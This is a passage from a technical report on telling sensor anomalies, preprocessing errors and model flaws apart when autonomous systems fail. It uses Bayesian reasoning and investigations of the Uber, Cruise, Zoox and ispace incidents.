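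To avoid counting evidence twice, the engineer can measure how often the two results occur together under each cause and use that frequency as a single likelihood. If there isn't enough data to do this, it is safer to use only the more informative test. Fault trees, a common tool in safety analysis, have a related weakness. Gansch and colleagues explain that these trees treat basic causes as independent, even though one cause can make another more likely, as when heavy traffic increases the chance that something blocks a sensor's view.

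*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measures how wrongly assuming that perception errors are independent affects a system that estimates the state of its surroundings. When the errors had a common cause, choosing only the most probable state worked badly, and keeping a set of candidate states worked better. The set's true probability stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the calculated probability, although the set could be up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. This supports reporting the cause of a missed pedestrian as "a sensor anomaly or a model flaw" when the evidence can't reliably distinguish the two.

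### When the verdict should be "undetermined"

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, even if none of them is right. Suppose a yes-or-no test has a result that occurs in 2% of sensor anomalies and 0.1% of the other cases. With the original priors, a sensor anomaly would get a probability of 0.83, although this result is rare under every listed cause. The engineer should suspect a faulty test or a cause missing from the list, such as corrupted computer memory.

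*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) presents a method that does not always return a verdict. It runs a Kalman filter for each hypothesized fault and rejects any hypothesis whose innovations are too large or too small to fit. If it rejects every hypothesis, it resets them all to equal probabilities and continues with new data, because a single rejection may be due to chance. It names a fault only when that fault's probability exceeds 0.95.

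They tested it on a simulated system of two water tanks with three possible leaks. The true fault was on the list in 80% of the trials. Without the rejection and reset steps, the error rate settled at 20%, because the method always misidentified an unlisted fault as a listed one. With rejection alone it settled at 4%, and with both steps it approached zero as the method used more data.

More data doesn't help if two faults would produce the same measurements. In a simulated Mars satellite, the diagnosis was wrong more than 45% of the time under normal steering, even with long recordings. Choosing movements that quickly separated the hypotheses reduced the errors. An engineer with only one recording may not be able to do this. If the raw lidar data are missing, for example, a dirty sensor window and a ground filter that deleted the pedestrian's points could both explain an empty input, and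 replaying the recording would not show which was responsible.

These results suggest some rules for reporting:

| Situation | Verdict to report |
|---|---|
| One cause passes a threshold set in advance, and reasonable changes to the priors and likelihoods keep it there | That cause, with its probability |
| Two causes remain plausible | Both causes, and the test that would best separate them |
| No listed cause predicts the results well | Undetermined, with an unlisted cause or a faulty test as possible explanations |
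| The remaining causes predict the same results in every available test | Undetermined, with the missing data that would be needed |

A report should also give the priors, so that a reader who disagrees with them can redo the calculation with different ones. A verdict of "undetermined" is more useful when it lists what the tests have ruled out. In the example, a preprocessing error has a probability of 0.02, so the engineer can stop searching the preprocessing code unless there is reason to doubt the reference pipeline.

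The threshold should depend on the decision that the verdict will support. Cleaning a lidar window is cheap and harmless, so a probability of 0.74 is enough to justify it. Blaming the lidar's supplier for an accident, or deciding that the network doesn't need retraining, requires much stronger evidence. Even the 0.93 reached after a successful repair is below the 0.95 that Kong and colleagues required.

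## What investigations of real failures established

Investigators of real failures have to find a cause that nobody introduced on purpose, often with incomplete data. Official and company documents on two car crashes, a recall and a failed Moon landing show what evidence investigators used and how precisely they could identify the cause.

### Tempe, 2018: detected but never recognized

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She wore a dark coat and was not at a crosswalk. The vehicle had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel.

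Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a comprehensive set of logs and video, far more than the recording rules described earlier would require. It also played back the sensor data for the investigators, who built a timeline from it. This is a shortened version of the one in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

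| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switching between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
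| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The system normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the system treated the pedestrian as stationary. When a classification lasted, the system predicted she would travel along the lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

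When the system finally predicted a collision, the pedestrian was about 22 metres ahead. At 70 km/h, the car needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s². The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The driving system reported no sensor failures, but the early detections are better evidence that the sensors were working. The car's logged speed and position imply that the radar first detected the pedestrian at about 108 metres and the lidar at about 100, close to the lidar's stated range of just over 100 metres. Technicians had also calibrated the sensors five days earlier.

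The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a form of replacement test. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The newer version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The recorded data therefore contained enough information to avoid the crash. But Uber replaced the whole software version, so the test doesn't show which change mattered and can't rule out a preprocessing error in the old version. Uber also reported the result itself, after having six months to study the crash.

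The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB also explained that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the missing label, but not why the classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The timeline shows when the classification changed, but doesn't identify what in the lidar data caused the changes.

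### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 6 metres, dragging her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The public version omits many technical passages.

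Exponent analysed the impact and the dragging separately. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact. To avoid the impact, it would have had to start at least 0.78 seconds earlier, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, but said the car's failure to anticipate her entering its lane was a contributing factor. The paths the car predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software did not account for the possible consequences of such a collision.

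The dragging resulted from a chain of errors:

1. Just before impact, the lidars used for collision detection had a view of only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
2. The car's estimate of her position was therefore wrong, and its collision software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a less severe response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane.
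4. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.

A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and it treated the difference as a malfunction. This was a classical redundancy check, based on the fact that a car's wheels should turn consistently. The discrepancy was real, but it was probably caused by the trapped pedestrian rather than a faulty part.

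Exponent inspected the car and read its 19 maintenance orders to look for defects. On the morning of the crash, the car had generated a request to recalibrate its right front camera. Technicians had cleaned the sensors and run calibration tests, which confirmed that they had resolved the problem. Exponent found no reported hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It then went through the recorded data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's visualization tool, and questioned the company's engineers.

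This work also showed that the car's classification of the pedestrian, which became intermittent in the last seconds before impact, did not cause the dragging. The collision software responded to every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed the response. Someone who read only the detection log might have blamed the classification.

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the misidentification of the collision as a side impact, and that the wrong position estimate and the map error contributed. For the incident as a whole, Exponent wrote that it was "not possible to assign a single root cause". The firm relied on data from Cruise that it could not guarantee were complete, and it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

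Some evidence lay outside the logs. A law firm's report, which Cruise released with the analysis, describes remote assistants who were in contact with the car. According to interview notes, two of them said the car had moved after the impact, and one could "see and hear bumps". The law firm found no indication that Cruise had spoken to them until weeks later.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 units and lists the collision detection subsystem as the defective equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was already investigating how cautiously Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA noted that Cruise said the recall concerned the car's behaviour after a collision. The recall therefore addressed the dragging, but not the failure to anticipate the first impact.

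### Zoox, 2026: a recall without a stated cause

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire, before anyone had put out traffic cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed under remote guidance. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that a week earlier the top US car-safety official had criticized a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency services.

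Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with NHTSA on 8 July, says that the company's software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank in this filing and in its amended filing of 16 July, although both state that the company had investigated the root cause and discussed it with NHTSA. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), lists the affected component as self-driving software.

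The filing doesn't establish whether the cause was a sensor limit, a preprocessing error or a model flaw. "Software" could mean the preprocessing, a neural network or the rules that decide how the car drives. "Detect and respond" also covers two failures, since the car may have missed the smoke, or recognized it and driven on.

On 15 July, Zoox released an update that improves the software's "existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. The company presumably believes that its sensors record enough to recognize smoke, which makes a defective sensor less likely. A sensor limit could still have contributed, because new software can make a car stop before smoke that its sensors can't see through. Zoox also strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from fires, which would help whatever the cause. It found no other event of this kind, so it had no second recording to compare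 with the first.

Other recall filings are similarly vague. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, about unexpected braking, mentions "diminished sensor precision" when other road users follow closely, but gives the cause only as "NR". Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, about wrong predictions of how articulated vehicles move, also gives the cause as "NR". Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) is more specific. It describes how a stationary or very slow vehicle could stop detecting a person lying right beside it and then drive off, but this could still result from either a blind spot or a tracking error.

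### The Moon, 2025: a range finder that reported too late

The Japanese company ispace lost its Resilience lander on 6 June 2025. The lander used classical navigation and relied on a laser range finder to measure its distance from the surface. ispace (2025) found that valid range measurements had arrived late and the lander could not slow down in time. The range finder provided no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up (Sookdeo, 2025, *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*). Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the last telemetry showed the lander 193 metres above the surface, travelling at 42 metres a second. At that speed, it would have hit the ground in less than five seconds.

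ispace worked by elimination. Telemetry showed no fault in the guidance software, the propulsion or the power supply, which left the range finder. The review found no mounting error, and the lander had descended nearly upright, so the range finder was unlikely to have been pointing in the wrong direction. ispace concluded that it had probably either deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected.

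*Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that ispace had narrowed the hardware failure down to four possible factors but still didn't know exactly what had happened. The original unit is on the Moon and can't be tested, but tests on another unit of the same model could help.

The company's first lander had crashed in 2023, also without a correct altitude. According to the newsletter Moon Monday, its navigation software had rejected correct readings from a working range finder. The two crashes looked alike but had opposite causes. The first also shows that classical fault tests can reject an accurate sensor.

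ispace later commissioned a review that looked beyond the range finder to the wider system and the company's decisions. Its seven recommendations, listed in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include choosing suppliers more carefully, testing more, and improving fault detection and isolation. Besides outside experts, the group included ispace's chief technology officer and several other company staff, so it was only partly independent.

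### Logs and engineering knowledge, not attribution maps

The four cases differ in how much evidence the public can examine:

| Case | Main published evidence | Stated cause | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Sensor playback, video, a rerun with newer software | Inattentive operator; poor risk management contributed | Why the classification kept changing |
| Cruise | Frame-by-frame review, maintenance records, calculated stopping distances | Frontal impact registered as a side impact | Why the system did not track the visible legs |
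| Zoox | A short account of the event | None | Which part of the system failed |
| ispace | Telemetry, assembly checks | Range finder hardware | Whether the unit deteriorated or was never good enough |

None of these investigators described an attribution method. Exponent may have used one in work that the public version omits, but its published conclusions rest on quantities a person can read, such as an object's position, the side on which an impact was registered and the edge of a lane on a map.

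That was possible because the systems produced readable intermediate results. Uber's log, for example, recorded whether the radar or the lidar had classified the object. A network that merges its sensors' features would not produce such a record by default, so these cases don't show that logs alone would be enough to diagnose a failure in one. In both car crashes, the investigators traced the consequences of a wrong or missing classification by the perception software but did not publish a reason for it.

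### How the stated causes fit the three categories

The ispace case comes closest to a sensor anomaly, but it is one only if the range finder had deteriorated or was a defective unit. If a healthy unit would have recorded the same data, the error was in choosing or testing that model of range finder, which ispace had adopted because the supplier had discontinued the previous one.

Uber did not plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is what ISO calls an insufficiency of specification. The rule that discarded earlier positions was a design error in the tracking and path prediction, and the one-second delay was a decision about braking. Neither was a sensor anomaly or a preprocessing error. Calling them model flaws would suggest retraining a network, when the remedy was to change a rule.

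In the Cruise crash, the lidars were working but their view was blocked, so their data were not anomalous. The map error resembles a preprocessing error, because the software used wrong reference data, but a map isn't sensor data. The failure to track legs that were visible to a camera may have been a model flaw, though Exponent did not classify it as one. The Zoox filing has too little detail to support any of the three labels.

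The stated causes also depend on each document's purpose. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign blame. It therefore named an inattentive operator as the probable cause, even though the perception system had misclassified the pedestrian for more than five seconds. A recall filing has to identify the affected vehicles and the remedy, and it can do both without explaining the fault. To estimate how often each kind of fault occurs, an engineer would have to reclassify each case from its timeline rather than count the causes in official findings. Recalls like Zoox's have no detailed public timeline.
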